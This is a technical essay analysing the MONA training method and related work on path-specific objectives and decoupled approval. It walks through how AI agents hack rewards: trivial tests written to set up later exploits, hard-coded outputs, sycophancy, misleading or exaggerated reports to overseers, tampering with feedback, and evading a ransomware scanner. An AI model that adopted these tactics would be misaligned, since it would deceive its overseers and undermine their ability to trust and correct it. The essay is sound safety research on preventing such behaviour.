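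The agent receives credit for $M$ immediate rewards and for the overseer's approval of the last action in that window. With $M = 1$, this is the MONA objective. (The formula in the paper continues the sum to $i+M$ and takes the approval at $i+M+1$. No value of $M$ turns that into the one-step objective, so the version here lowers both indices.)

The same proof works with longer paths. In the diagram, the utilities of $a_i$ are now the immediate rewards from $r_i^I$ to $r_{i+M-1}^I$, together with the approval $r_{i+M-1}^A$. The longest path to a utility node runs through the states $s_i$ to $s_{i+M-1}$. For the first action of a five-step episode, the boundary moves as follows.

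| Horizon $M$ | Utilities of $a_1$ | States that admit an incentive | States that admit none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MONA) | $r_1^I, r_1^A$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ to $s_5$ |
| 2 | $r_1^I, r_2^I, r_2^A$ | $s_1, s_2$ | $s_3$ to $s_5$ |
| 3 | $r_1^I$ to $r_3^I$, $r_3^A$ | $s_1$ to $s_3$ | $s_4, s_5$ |
| 5 | $r_1^I$ to $r_5^I$, $r_5^A$ | $s_1$ to $s_5$ | none |

In the last row, no later steps remain for the approval to cover. If the approval is zero, the objective is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The coding example has only two steps, so a horizon of two covers the whole episode and would bring back the trivial tests.

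The window moves forward one step with each action. With $M = 2$, the objective for the first action includes rewards from steps 1 and 2, and the objective for the second includes rewards from steps 2 and 3. Discounting shrinks distant rewards gradually, but the window gives full or nearly full weight to rewards inside it and none to those outside it.

Horizons longer than one step introduce a complication. With $M = 2$, the agent may accept a lower reward in step 2 to get a higher one in step 3. This changes the step 2 reward, which is one of the first action's utilities. The best first action can therefore depend on the rewards available in step 3, even though $r_3$ is not one of its utilities. The path criterion doesn't capture this dependence, because it treats the second action's policy as given, and the dependence comes from how training arrives at that policy. Farquhar and colleagues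 call this a complicated coupling with effects that are hard to predict. They expect it to be more benign than optimizing for the distant rewards directly, but don't prove this. The problem doesn't arise with $M = 1$, because no later action affects the rewards that are optimized.

Lengthening the horizon does not always raise the return either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent with a horizon of one gets the best possible total, 91, while an agent with a horizon of two gets −91. For example, the rewards could be 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other. With a horizon of one, the agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the better path. With a horizon of two, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the worse path. With a horizon of three, it compares 91 with −91 and takes the better path again.

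## How does the guarantee read as a path-specific objective?

The MONA theorem removes incentives by counting fewer rewards as utilities. A designer can also keep every reward as a utility but credit an action only with the part of its effect that travels along chosen causal paths. Farquhar and colleagues proposed such objectives in 2022, three years before the MONA paper, and called them path-specific objectives. MONA is an especially simple case, which explains why it needs no simulator of the environment and why it leaves in place some incentives that cutting different causal paths would remove.

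### The effect along one path

The underlying idea comes from causal statistics. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know how effective the drug would be without the headaches. A trial that bans aspirin would not measure this, because some patients take aspirin for other reasons. In the right comparison, each patient gets the drug and the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

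Pearl's general definition starts from a causal graph and a selected set of arrows, $g$. The cause changes from a reference value $x^*$ to a new value $x$, but the change spreads only through the arrows in $g$. Every other arrow carries the value its parent variable would have had under $x^*$. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

Suppose $Z$ depends on $X$, $W$ depends on $Z$ and $X$, and $Y$ depends on $Z$ and $W$. Leaving out the random inputs, the effect along the single path $X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow W \rightarrow Y$ is

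$$f_Y\big(z^*, f_W(f_Z(x), x^*)\big) - Y_{x^*},$$

where each $f$ computes one variable from its parents and $z^*$ is the value of $Z$ under $x^*$. $Z$ appears here with two values at once. $W$ receives the new one and $Y$ receives the old one, so no experiment that holds $Z$ constant can isolate this path.

To turn the effect into an objective for an agent, Farquhar and colleagues specify three things: a subgraph $G'$ that contains the arrows that count, a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions, and a default action $\bar a$ for comparison. The objective for an action $a$ is

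$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,\mathcal{U},\epsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}}.$$

$\mathrm{SE}$ is Pearl's path-specific effect, $\mathcal{U}$ is the total return, and $\epsilon$ is one draw of all the randomness in the model $\mathcal{M}$. The agent chooses the action that maximizes this quantity on average.

### Delicate state

The 2022 paper proposes these objectives for environments in which part of the state is "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. A designer may have no defensible way to rank beliefs in a reward, but a recommender system that tries to change them could do damage.

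A state can be hard to reward for other reasons. The law may forbid deliberately influencing it, as with the market price of an asset. The state may also be the physical implementation of the reward function, so an agent that modifies it can erase the penalty for doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow through which the agent's actions could reach the delicate state. They then compute the return as if that state had developed as it would after the default action, so any reward the agent obtains by changing it doesn't count. The agent can still respond to the delicate state and may change it by accident, so the method also needs side effects to be mostly harmless.

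### MONA as a cut in time

The recommender system that earns utility from predicted clicks fits both frameworks. It is a special case of MONA, and the 2022 paper describes it as a path-specific objective that holds the user's preferences fixed. The MONA paper cites the 2022 paper only as related work and does not derive its objective from it, so the derivation that follows comes from neither paper.

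Take the diagram's numbering, in which the action $a_i$ produces the state $s_i$, and let the return include both scores from every step:

$$\mathcal{U} = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\left(r_j^I + r_j^A\right).$$

Rewards from before step $i$ are already fixed, so they make no difference. Step $i$ affects later steps through the arrow from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ and, once the later policy is specified, through the arrow from $s_i$ to $a_{i+1}$. The cut has to remove both arrows. In the coding example, if only the first were cut, trivial tests could still influence the second step by leading the agent to write a constant function.

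With both arrows gone, $s_{i+1}$ takes the value it would have had after the default action, and so does everything that follows it. Let a bar mark these default values. The path-specific effect of $a_i = a$ is then

$$\Big[r_i^I(a) + r_i^A(a) + \sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}(\bar r_j^I + \bar r_j^A)\Big] - \Big[\bar r_i^I + \bar r_i^A + \sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}(\bar r_j^I + \bar r_j^A)\Big].$$

The sums cancel, which leaves

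$$r_i^I(a) + r_i^A(a) - \left(\bar r_i^I + \bar r_i^A\right).$$

The part in parentheses is the same for every $a$, so the action with the largest path-specific effect on the total return is the one that maximizes $r^I + r^A$, which is the MONA objective.

The default action, the later policy and the discount factor no longer affect the choice. In the coding example, thorough tests earn 0.8 in step 1 and trivial tests earn 0.7. If trivial tests are the default, the step 2 reward is 1.0 whatever the agent does, so the totals are 1.8 for thorough tests and 1.7 for trivial ones. If thorough tests are the default, the step 2 reward is 0.75, and the totals are 1.55 and 1.45. Thorough tests come out 0.1 ahead under either default. No agent could earn 1.8, because that total combines the step 1 reward for thorough tests with the step 2 reward for a constant function that would fail them.

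Unlike the theorem's diagram, the path-specific version counts later rewards as utilities, but it cuts every path from the action to them. By the path criterion, it too admits no incentive to control later states. The cut applies only to the calculation of credit, so the action still changes the future in the real environment.

The derivation accounts for MONA's myopic optimization but not for its approval. If the return contained only the environment's rewards, the same cut would leave $r_i^I$, the purely greedy objective. Approval is added separately. Including it in an uncut return would be slightly odd, because the same future would be counted twice, once as a forecast and once when the rewards arrive.

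In effect, MONA treats everything after the present step as delicate. This is much broader than treating only beliefs or market prices that way, but it fits the problem MONA addresses, where the designer can't say in advance which later states an agent might exploit.

### Why experience is enough to estimate it

Path-specific effects have a practical drawback, which is that data often can't determine them. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found exactly when this happens. Suppose the cause affects a variable $R$ along a path that counts, and $R$ then affects the outcome along one path that counts and another that doesn't. They call $R$ a recanting witness, because it has to behave as if the cause had one value along one path and a different value along the other. In models where each source of randomness affects only one variable, the effect is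 unidentifiable if and only if such a variable exists. Not even a complete set of experiments would then determine it. (The 2022 paper's restatement of this result contains a stray "no" that reverses the condition.)

Their medical example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is a recanting witness here because the question requires its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival, but its value without AZT for its effect through antibiotics. A later paper, *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), reformulates such questions without counterfactuals that mix two treatments, and finds that the two approaches still differ when there is a recanting witness.

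In MONA's graph, $s_i$ is a recanting witness because it affects the return both through the present scores, which the objective includes, and through $s_{i+1}$, which it excludes. The path-specific effect is therefore unidentifiable under the general criterion, yet a MONA agent learns it from ordinary training episodes.

Two models from the proof by Avin and colleagues help resolve this. In both, a hidden variable takes one of three equally likely values, and $R$ is either 0 or 1.

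| Hidden value | Model A: $R$ under default | Model A: $R$ under action | Model B: $R$ under default | Model B: $R$ under action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every experiment gives the same results in both models, with $R$ averaging 2/3 under the default and 1/3 under the action. But the action changes $R$ in every case in model A and in only a third of cases in model B. No experiment can reveal this difference, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the action.

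Suppose that the present reward equals $R$ under the action and the later reward equals $R$ under the default, as the path-specific calculation requires. If the return is the product of the two, its average is 0 in model A and 1/3 in model B, so experiments can't determine it. If the return is their sum, its average is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 in both models, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate averages and not on how the two values of $R$ are correlated.

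Returns in reinforcement learning are sums, so the later terms cancel and leave the average of $r_i^I + r_i^A$ after each action. An agent can estimate this by taking the action and recording the two scores. Avin and colleagues mention that linear models escape their criterion, but MONA only needs the final addition of rewards to be linear, and the environment can be arbitrarily complex.

The argument requires the overseer to compute the approval from $s_i$ alone. If the overseer also looks at $s_{i+1}$, the path-specific objective requires the approval of a mismatched pair, which combines the state that the action produced with the next state that would have followed the default. Training episodes contain only matched pairs, so an agent that learns from them maximizes a different objective, and the equivalence with MONA fails at the same point as the theorem.

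### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route is so slow that the agent earns a reward of only 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which clears the route but earns no reward itself.

| Where the person is | Take the long path | Take the short path | Push |
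|---|---|---|---|
| On the path | Earns 1, episode ends | Nothing happens | Person lands in the river |
| In the river | Earns 1, episode ends | Earns 10, episode ends | Nothing happens |

An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the person and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate. Its objective evaluates each plan as if the person stayed put, so the short path has a value of zero and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

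The 2022 paper tests this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time. The agent occasionally pushes the person by accident and then uses the clear path, which raises its average return from 1 to 1.43. The paper acknowledges that a designer could also solve this example by penalizing pushing. But the person's position represents states for which nobody knows what penalty to write.

A myopic agent without approval behaves the same way in this environment. With the person on the path, the long path earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With the person in the river, the short path earns 10.

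Approval can change the outcome. Once the person is out of the way, the rest of the episode is worth 10, so an overseer who thinks only about ice cream might give pushing an approval of 10. Any approval above 1 is enough to make the agent push. If this score is a forecast, the theorem still holds, and the agent pushes the person only because the overseer's approval already rewards it for the expected result.

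An overseer who objects to the push would score it low, so MONA's protection here depends on the overseer recognizing that the action is bad. For the path-specific agent, the designer makes that judgement in advance by marking the person's position as delicate, so no one has to make it when the agent acts.

### Cutting by time and cutting by variable

Suppose a locked gate, rather than a person, blocks the short path, and the agent can use a step to unlock it for no immediate reward. A designer would want this preparation. The methods then compare as follows.

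| Objective | Person in the way | Gate in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Pushes, then takes the short path | Unlocks, then takes the short path |
| Path-specific, person's position delicate | Takes the long path | Unlocks, then takes the short path |
| Myopic, no approval | Takes the long path | Takes the long path |
| MONA | Pushes if approval of pushing exceeds 1 | Unlocks if approval of unlocking exceeds 1 |

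A path-specific objective can cut causal paths by variable, which removes the agent's credit for pushing but keeps its credit for unlocking. Myopic optimization cuts them by time and removes both, so the overseer has to restore the credit for unlocking through approval.

In return, a cut in time requires less of the designer, who only has to know where a step ends to use MONA. Under the 2022 method, the designer has to draw the causal graph, decide which variables are delicate, and estimate how they would have developed by default. For that estimate, the paper suggests simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how the state usually changes, or freezing the state at its current value. It acknowledges that deciding how to divide up a real environment is difficult, and that deciding what counts as delicate is partly an ethical question.

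A cut between steps doesn't block effects within a step. Suppose a single action pushes the person aside and runs down the short path, so that the person's position changes between the action and its immediate reward. The action earns 10 at once, so a MONA agent takes it unless the overseer's approval is below −9. The path-specific agent still evaluates the action as if the person had stayed put, finds that it earns nothing, and takes the long path.

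### Decoupled approval

The same gap exists for the approval signal, and decoupled approval is an attempt to close it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study agents that can interfere with the feedback they learn from. These agents already optimize myopically for approval that accounts for long-term consequences, so they resemble MONA agents without an environment reward. Uesato and colleagues show that optimizing this way isn't enough to prevent tampering.

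Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the supervisor's true approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount by which the next state $s'$ distorts the recorded score. A standard myopic agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \Big(\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[c_{s'}\mid s,a\right]\Big).$$

For example, suppose honest work has a true approval of 1, while tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 5 to the score the system records in that step. The agent sees a score of 1 for honest work and 5 for tampering, so it tampers.

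Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. Training then strengthens or weakens only $k$. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, questions about honest work receive an average score of $1 + 5p$ and questions about tampering receive $5p$, so honest work scores 1 higher on average regardless of $p$.

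The proof applies the same reasoning to a policy-gradient update, which adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the score. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[c_{s'}\right]\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right].$$

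The second term splits into a product because $k$ is independent of the action that produced $s'$. Its last factor is zero because a policy's probabilities always sum to one. The distortion therefore vanishes on average, leaving the update that the true approval would have given. In a simulated 3D environment built to study tampering, standard agents learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided it and still performed the task well.

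In the 2022 paper's terms, the delicate state is the mechanism that records the score, and its default value comes from an independent draw from the agent's own policy. The path-specific objective therefore cuts the causal path, within a single step, from an action to the corruption of that action's score.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. If tampering in the example added 5 only to scores for tampering, honest work would average 1 and tampering would average $5p$, so an agent that already tampered more than a fifth of the time would learn to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption violate their assumption, and note that learning is impossible if corruption can take any form.

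A developer could decouple MONA's approval in this way, since an overseer can judge an action the agent never takes. The immediate reward $r^I$ is harder to decouple, because a test suite can't return a pass rate for code that nobody has run. That reward still comes from the action the agent carried out, including any tampering in it.

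## Which reward hacks keep their incentive?

In the MONA diagram, an action's only utilities are its immediate reward and its approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to use hacks that raise either score in the present step, but not hacks that only bring reward later, however large that reward is.

Whether a hack keeps its incentive under MONA depends on when its reward arrives, which is slightly different from how many undesired actions it involves. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then uses only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. To test whether the hack needed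 coordination between the two steps, they also had an untrained model make decisions from the same summaries. Early in training, the trained model had only a small advantage over the untrained one, so they describe the early hack as single-step. But the reward for a slanted summary arrives one step later, with the decision. MONA doesn't credit that reward to the summary, so even this one-action hack loses its incentive.

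### Hacks that pay within the step

Some hacks exploit a flaw in the immediate reward. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a long if-else statement with one branch for each test. It did this in the last step, after the tests existed, so MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning gave it the same incentive. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often under ordinary reinforcement learning, but he didn't know why. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged it by subtracting 0.002 from the reward for every character of code.

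Such a penalty removes the incentive to hard-code outputs only if an honest solution passes enough tests. In a hypothetical example, ten hard-coded branches take 400 characters and earn 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An honest function of 150 characters earns its pass rate minus 0.3, so it earns more than hard-coding only if it passes more than half of the tests. On a harder problem, where the honest function passes four tests out of ten, it earns 0.1, so hard-coding still earns more.

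Sycophancy has no such bug to fix, because the reward measures whether the user likes the reply, and the user does like a sycophantic one. The incentive is the same whether the designer counts the user's rating as immediate reward or as approval, since the objective adds the two.

An agent can also mislead the overseer about an action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, just after stating their theorem, that the agent still gains by making a human rater think an action will lead to desirable outcomes. Suppose an agent proposes moving a company's records to a new database and omits to mention that the old backups will then be useless. The overseer expects the move to go smoothly and gives high approval. Unlike the flattered user, this overseer may dislike the agent's manner and still give a high score, because the overseer is mistaken about what will happen next.

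Farquhar and colleagues let an agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, but concede that this can make single-step hacks more likely.

Persuasion could weaken the protection against multi-step hacks too. In the earlier coding example, the MONA agent writes thorough tests only because they score 0.1 higher than trivial ones. If a persuasive explanation could raise either set of tests to the maximum score of 1, the agent would have no reason to prefer the thorough ones. Lindner told Filan that a superhuman system might well make a bad strategy look good, but that training would not push it to do so. He is right in the limited sense that MONA gives an agent no extra reward for choosing an action that sets up a later exploit, but it does reward the agent for making its action look good.

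An agent may also tamper with the score itself before the step ends. Decoupled approval can prevent this if the tampering distorts all scores equally.

### Influence that pays later

The same overseer usually scores many steps, so an agent might try to change how they will judge its future work. Suppose an agent reports to its overseer after every step, has ten more steps to come, and can write its current report in three ways. The scores in this example are invented.

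| Report | Approval now | Approval in each later step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain account of the results | 0.70 | 0.50 | 5.70 |
| Complaint that the overseer is too strict | 0.65 | 0.60 | 6.65 |
| Exaggerated account of the results | 0.80 | 0.60 | 6.80 |

If the agent has to choose between the plain report and the complaint, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the complaint, because ten more lenient judgements are worth more than the 0.05 it loses now. MONA favours the plain report, because neither later approvals nor later rewards count towards the present action.

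If exaggeration is also possible, both methods reward it. The MONA agent exaggerates for the extra 0.10 in this step, and the overseer's inflated opinion then carries over to the next ten steps. Those later gains don't reinforce the exaggeration, but they still occur. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an overseer's judgement will stay sound over a long episode. It only removes the incentive to corrupt that judgement for later gain, which matters most when doing so would lower the agent's immediate reward.

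### Optimization inside a step

MONA is myopic between steps but not within a step. In the language model experiments, each of the two steps could contain up to 4,096 tokens. Farquhar and colleagues implemented MONA by splitting each recorded episode into single steps and running a standard policy gradient algorithm on them. A step's score depends on the finished output, so training can reinforce an early sentence because it helped a later one succeed. For example, the opening paragraph of an explanation can introduce a false premise that the last paragraph relies on, just as a constant function relies on trivial tests to pass. The definition still counts the two paragraphs as a single step because no reward or response from the environment comes between them.

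One of the paper's examples depends on where the step ends. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending emails with ransomware, malicious code that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company scans outgoing code and uses the scanner's alarms in training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent would not, because compressing the code wouldn't look more useful to the overseer than leaving it alone.

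MONA removes the incentive to evade the scanner if the agent compresses the code in one step and sends it in another, because the compression step then gets no credit for avoiding the alarm. If the agent does both in one step, the alarm lowers that step's reward, and compressing the code avoids the loss. The MONA agent then has the same incentive to evade the scanner as an ordinary agent, provided that something in the same step also rewards sending the email.

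Models that write out their reasoning before they answer raise the same issue. Developers often reward only the final answer, and Lindner told Filan that a model might learn to write strange things in its reasoning because they help it get a high reward at the end. He described this as a possible multi-step hack, but under the paper's definition the whole chain of reasoning is one step. For the theorem to apply, a developer would have to score the reasoning in pieces and not pass later scores back to earlier pieces.

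A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues sketched a setup in which a person compares two possible next pieces of reasoning while AI debaters argue for each. The person would mark down any leap they can't follow, even a correct one. These comparisons would train a judge model, whose scores would supply the approval.

### How long should a step be?

Most environments have a natural unit for a step, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server, which Farquhar and colleagues treat as a starting point. Like Lindner, they limit a step by the harm an agent could do within it, but they also want it to be short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The two limits can differ considerably. One short command can delete a company's data, while a reviewer may be able to judge a month of literature summaries that could do little damage.

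Lindner told Filan that finding these limits would take threat modelling (working out how a model could cause harm in a given time) and tests of how well the overseer performs over different lengths of work. He expects developers to combine MONA with amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Better oversight would allow longer steps. He also distinguished step lengths that an argument shows to be safe from a further range that only appears safe in tests. In that range, a developer would have to weigh the risk against the gain in performance.

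Very short steps have drawbacks too. In the comments under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, co-author Rohin Shah discussed an agent that books restaurant tables. If each action were about ten tokens, enough to click one button, he would let the agent take perhaps a hundred such actions per step. He also recommended showing the overseer the page that appears right after an action, to prevent simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link. The theorem allows this because that page is part of the state the action produces, which already has an arrow to the approval, but the overseer must not see how the booking eventually turns out.

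Shortening the step doesn't help against every hack. Filan suggested asking how long an AI needs to corrupt its overseer's judgement, and noted that for sycophancy the answer is "not very long". An agent can flatter its overseer in any step that lets it write to them.

### Are single-step hacks easier to detect?

Farquhar and colleagues assume that single-step hacks are easier to detect than multi-step ones, and they describe their argument for this assumption as pragmatic. Lindner defended the assumption to Filan. He argued that ten steps give the model more "attack surface" than one, when each step is the same size.

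For a fixed step size, this is hard to dispute, because with $k$ possible actions at each step, there are $k$ things to check in one step and $k^{10}$ possible sequences in ten. But we can conclude little from this about single steps in general. A 4,096-token program can take far more forms than ten commands of ten tokens each, and it can contain a hard-to-spot flaw that doesn't depend on a second step. The argument therefore favours short steps, and a developer loses some of the benefit by making them longer.

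The coding experiment gives mixed evidence. Both the if-else hack and the mature multi-step hack, in which the model wrote the same trivial test ten times, were easy to see in the finished code. The multi-step hack was much less obvious earlier in training. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word in a string, the ordinary agent wrote tests with only single words or an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. Farquhar and colleagues think this may have been the first sign of the exploit, before it was clear in the training curves. An overseer checking those tests one at a time would have found little wrong with their narrow choice of inputs.

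Sycophancy is a harder case for the argument because the whole hack is visible when the user rates the reply, and the user rewards it anyway. When an overseer's own preferences are the problem, easy access to the evidence doesn't help.

In the post, Farquhar and colleagues defend their other assumption, that single-step hacks do less harm. They argue that a hack confined to a small step is more likely to produce useless behaviour than a disaster, whereas rewards for distant outcomes encourage an agent to pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as money or access to more computers. This argument is stronger than the one about detection because it doesn't require the overseer to notice anything. Under MONA, an agent that acquires resources in one step gets no credit for what they make possible later, unless the overseer approves of acquiring them. The database example suggests that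 the claim about useless behaviour is less secure, since the misleading explanation takes one step but the company loses its backups for good.

### An overseer who imagines the future

In his 2020 essay against myopic training, Richard Ngo objects to the approval itself, separately from his point about goals that a model might learn internally. Filan raised this objection with Lindner, using the example of an AI that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines how the book will continue and scores the paragraph accordingly. If the book will turn out to be pro-AI propaganda, the overseer might still like the version they imagine, either because the propaganda persuades them even in imagination or because they notice only that it will sell. They would then approve the first paragraph, and the AI would learn to begin a long plan that the overseer ought to reject.

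The theorem still holds here because the approval is only a forecast. It holds for the same reason when an overseer approves of pushing the person off the path to the ice cream. Each later paragraph can earn approval in the same way.

Lindner accepted that a policy like this could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. He thought the objection assumes a model that already plans far ahead and is trying to deceive its overseer. Training changes a model through small improvements in its present score, so it matters more whether the early moves of a bad plan happen to score better than the alternatives. He expected they usually wouldn't, because they tend to look odd for the task.

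Filan responded with a story in which small improvements are enough. An AI that designs chemicals accidentally produces one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, predicts that they would then give a thumbs up, and so gives one now. The next chemical is slightly more toxic and scores slightly higher. Lindner said he could give no reason why this wouldn't work in the story. He added that an overseer who foresaw the whole sequence would probably be more suspicious than one who had already taken the drug, which is an advantage of judging in advance.

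A reward hack can keep its incentive when the overseer predicts the high reward but either can't predict how the agent will obtain it or doesn't recognize that the method is bad. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the preparation for it, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it disapproves. Lindner thought the case where the hack keeps its incentive was less likely than the other two and had trouble thinking of convincing scenarios for it, though he agreed that it could arise when the overseer relies on a prediction market.

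Filan then gave a more ordinary example, in which an AI sets up a computer program or a company, or instructs another person, to pursue some target. The overseer can correctly predict that the target will be met without knowing how, since they can't work through everything the program or company will do. Filan said a rule against creating such optimizers would be hard to apply because so many things count as one, including a conversation with friends.

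This problem seems more serious than those of the book and the drug, because people in any organization normally delegate work to others whose methods they can't foresee. It can arise even when the overseer has good judgement, if they approve of a plan because they expect it to succeed. Lindner agreed that such an overseer in effect builds the outcome reward into the approval. He called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said he had no general solution.

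## How can a multi-step hack return through the approval signal?

When an overseer approves of an action because they expect it to earn a high reward later, their approval brings back the later reward that MONA removed from the optimization. The overseer can learn about that reward by waiting to observe it, simulating it, or forecasting it. An agent may learn the same hack in each case, but the theorem fails only when the overseer observes the real outcome.

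In the coding example, the hack returns once the overseer adds more than 40% of the later reward to the approval. The approval was 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.7 for trivial ones, and the highest-scoring code then earned 0.75 with thorough tests and 1.0 with trivial ones. If the overseer adds a fraction $w$ of that later reward, thorough tests earn $0.8 + 0.75w$ and trivial tests earn $0.7 + 1.0w$, so the agent writes trivial tests when $w$ exceeds 0.4. At $w = 1$ the scores are 1.55 and 1.7, the same totals that ordinary reinforcement learning compares. The threshold equals the discount factor above which the ordinary agent preferred trivial tests, because $w$ and $\gamma$ multiply the same reward. An overseer can therefore use $w$ to undo the effect of MONA setting $\gamma$ to zero.

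### Observing, simulating and forecasting

The theorem assumes that the later state does not affect the approval. An overseer who scores the tests only after seeing how well the code did violates this assumption. Since one policy writes both the tests and the code, the agent can then coordinate the two as it does under ordinary reinforcement learning.

Developers can add this arrow without anyone waiting to see the outcome. Some methods automatically score the steps of a solution by checking which ones tend to lead to a correct final answer. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such methods, and in their post they give the general rule that approval must not include process rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

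A simulation is less straightforward. The overseer copies the present state into a simulator, lets some policy finish the task there, and uses the resulting reward as approval. In the diagram's numbering, where $a_i$ produces $s_i$, and with a tilde for simulated variables, the new path is

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow \tilde s_{i+1} \rightarrow \tilde r_{i+1} \rightarrow r_i^A.$$

The real state $s_{i+1}$ is not on this path, so the theorem's claim about real states remains true. The diagram does admit an incentive to control the simulated state. If the simulator is accurate, however, the same function $f$ produces both:

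$$s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_{i+1}, \epsilon), \qquad \tilde s_{i+1} = f(s_i, \tilde a_{i+1}, \tilde\epsilon).$$

The agent can influence the simulated state only through $s_i$, and $s_i$ influences the real state in the same way. If the agent writes trivial tests because code passes them easily in the simulation, code will pass them easily in reality too. The simulated and real futures differ only where the simulator leaves something out, or where the policy acting in the simulation behaves differently from the agent.

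When the overseer forecasts the later reward, the diagram gains no path and the theorem applies in full. But the agent still writes the trivial tests, because the overseer works out that code written for them can earn 1.0 and raises the approval accordingly. Any remaining protection comes from the overseer's errors. An overseer who doesn't notice that trivial tests make the second step easier will forecast the same later reward for both sets of tests, and the agent will then choose the thorough ones because of the original difference of 0.1.

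### Perfect approval of an imperfect reward

Two further theorems in the MONA paper describe what an agent learns when the approval is a good forecast. Both concern the return under the environment's own reward, $r^I$. Write $s$ for the state before an action and $s'$ for the state after it, and let $v^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can get from $s$. Farquhar and colleagues call approval ideal if it equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy:

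$$r^A(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v^*(s')\mid s,a\right].$$

(The paper's formula has no $\gamma$ because the value function includes the discount.) Theorem C.3 states that MONA with ideal approval produces a policy that is optimal for the whole episode.

For the proof, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v^*(s')\mid s,a\right].$$

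This equals $r^I + r^A$, so the MONA agent always picks an action that maximizes $Q^*$. We can show that its policy is optimal by working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step there is no later state, so the approval is zero and the agent maximizes the final reward, which is optimal. At any earlier step, if the agent's policy is optimal from the next step onwards, its return from $s$ is $Q^*(s,a)$ for the action $a$ it picks. That action has the highest $Q^*$, so no other policy can earn more from $s$. Repeating this argument for each earlier step covers the whole episode.

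Farquhar and colleagues present the theorem as an existence proof that MONA can find an optimal policy for any task if the approval is good enough. "Optimal" here means optimal for the measured return, and the proof does not depend on what the designer wants. If a multi-step hack is the only policy with the highest measured return, an agent with ideal approval must therefore learn it.

A designer would prefer approval that is ideal for the true objective. Farquhar and colleagues could provide this in their gridworld, a small simulated board, by deriving the approval from a policy that was optimal for the reward they intended. In an open-ended task, nobody can write that reward down. Even with such approval, Theorem C.3 wouldn't apply, because the immediate reward and the approval would measure different things. In the coding example, approval based on whether the finished function will work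 favours thorough tests, but the agent would still hard-code the outputs in step 2 for the immediate reward of 0.75.

### One step better than an expert

Theorem C.4 replaces the optimal policy with an expert's policy $\pi$, which may be far from optimal. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ if the expert acts from there to the end. The approval is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_\pi(s')\mid s,a]$, the discounted expected return if the expert takes over after the agent's action. According to the theorem, the MONA policy has an expected return at least as high as the expert's from every state.

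Let $m$ be the MONA policy and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ the return from taking $a$ once and letting the expert finish. The agent's objective is $Q_\pi$. At the last step, $m$ picks the highest reward available, so it does at least as well as the expert. At an earlier step, suppose $m$ does at least as well as the expert from the next state onwards. Then

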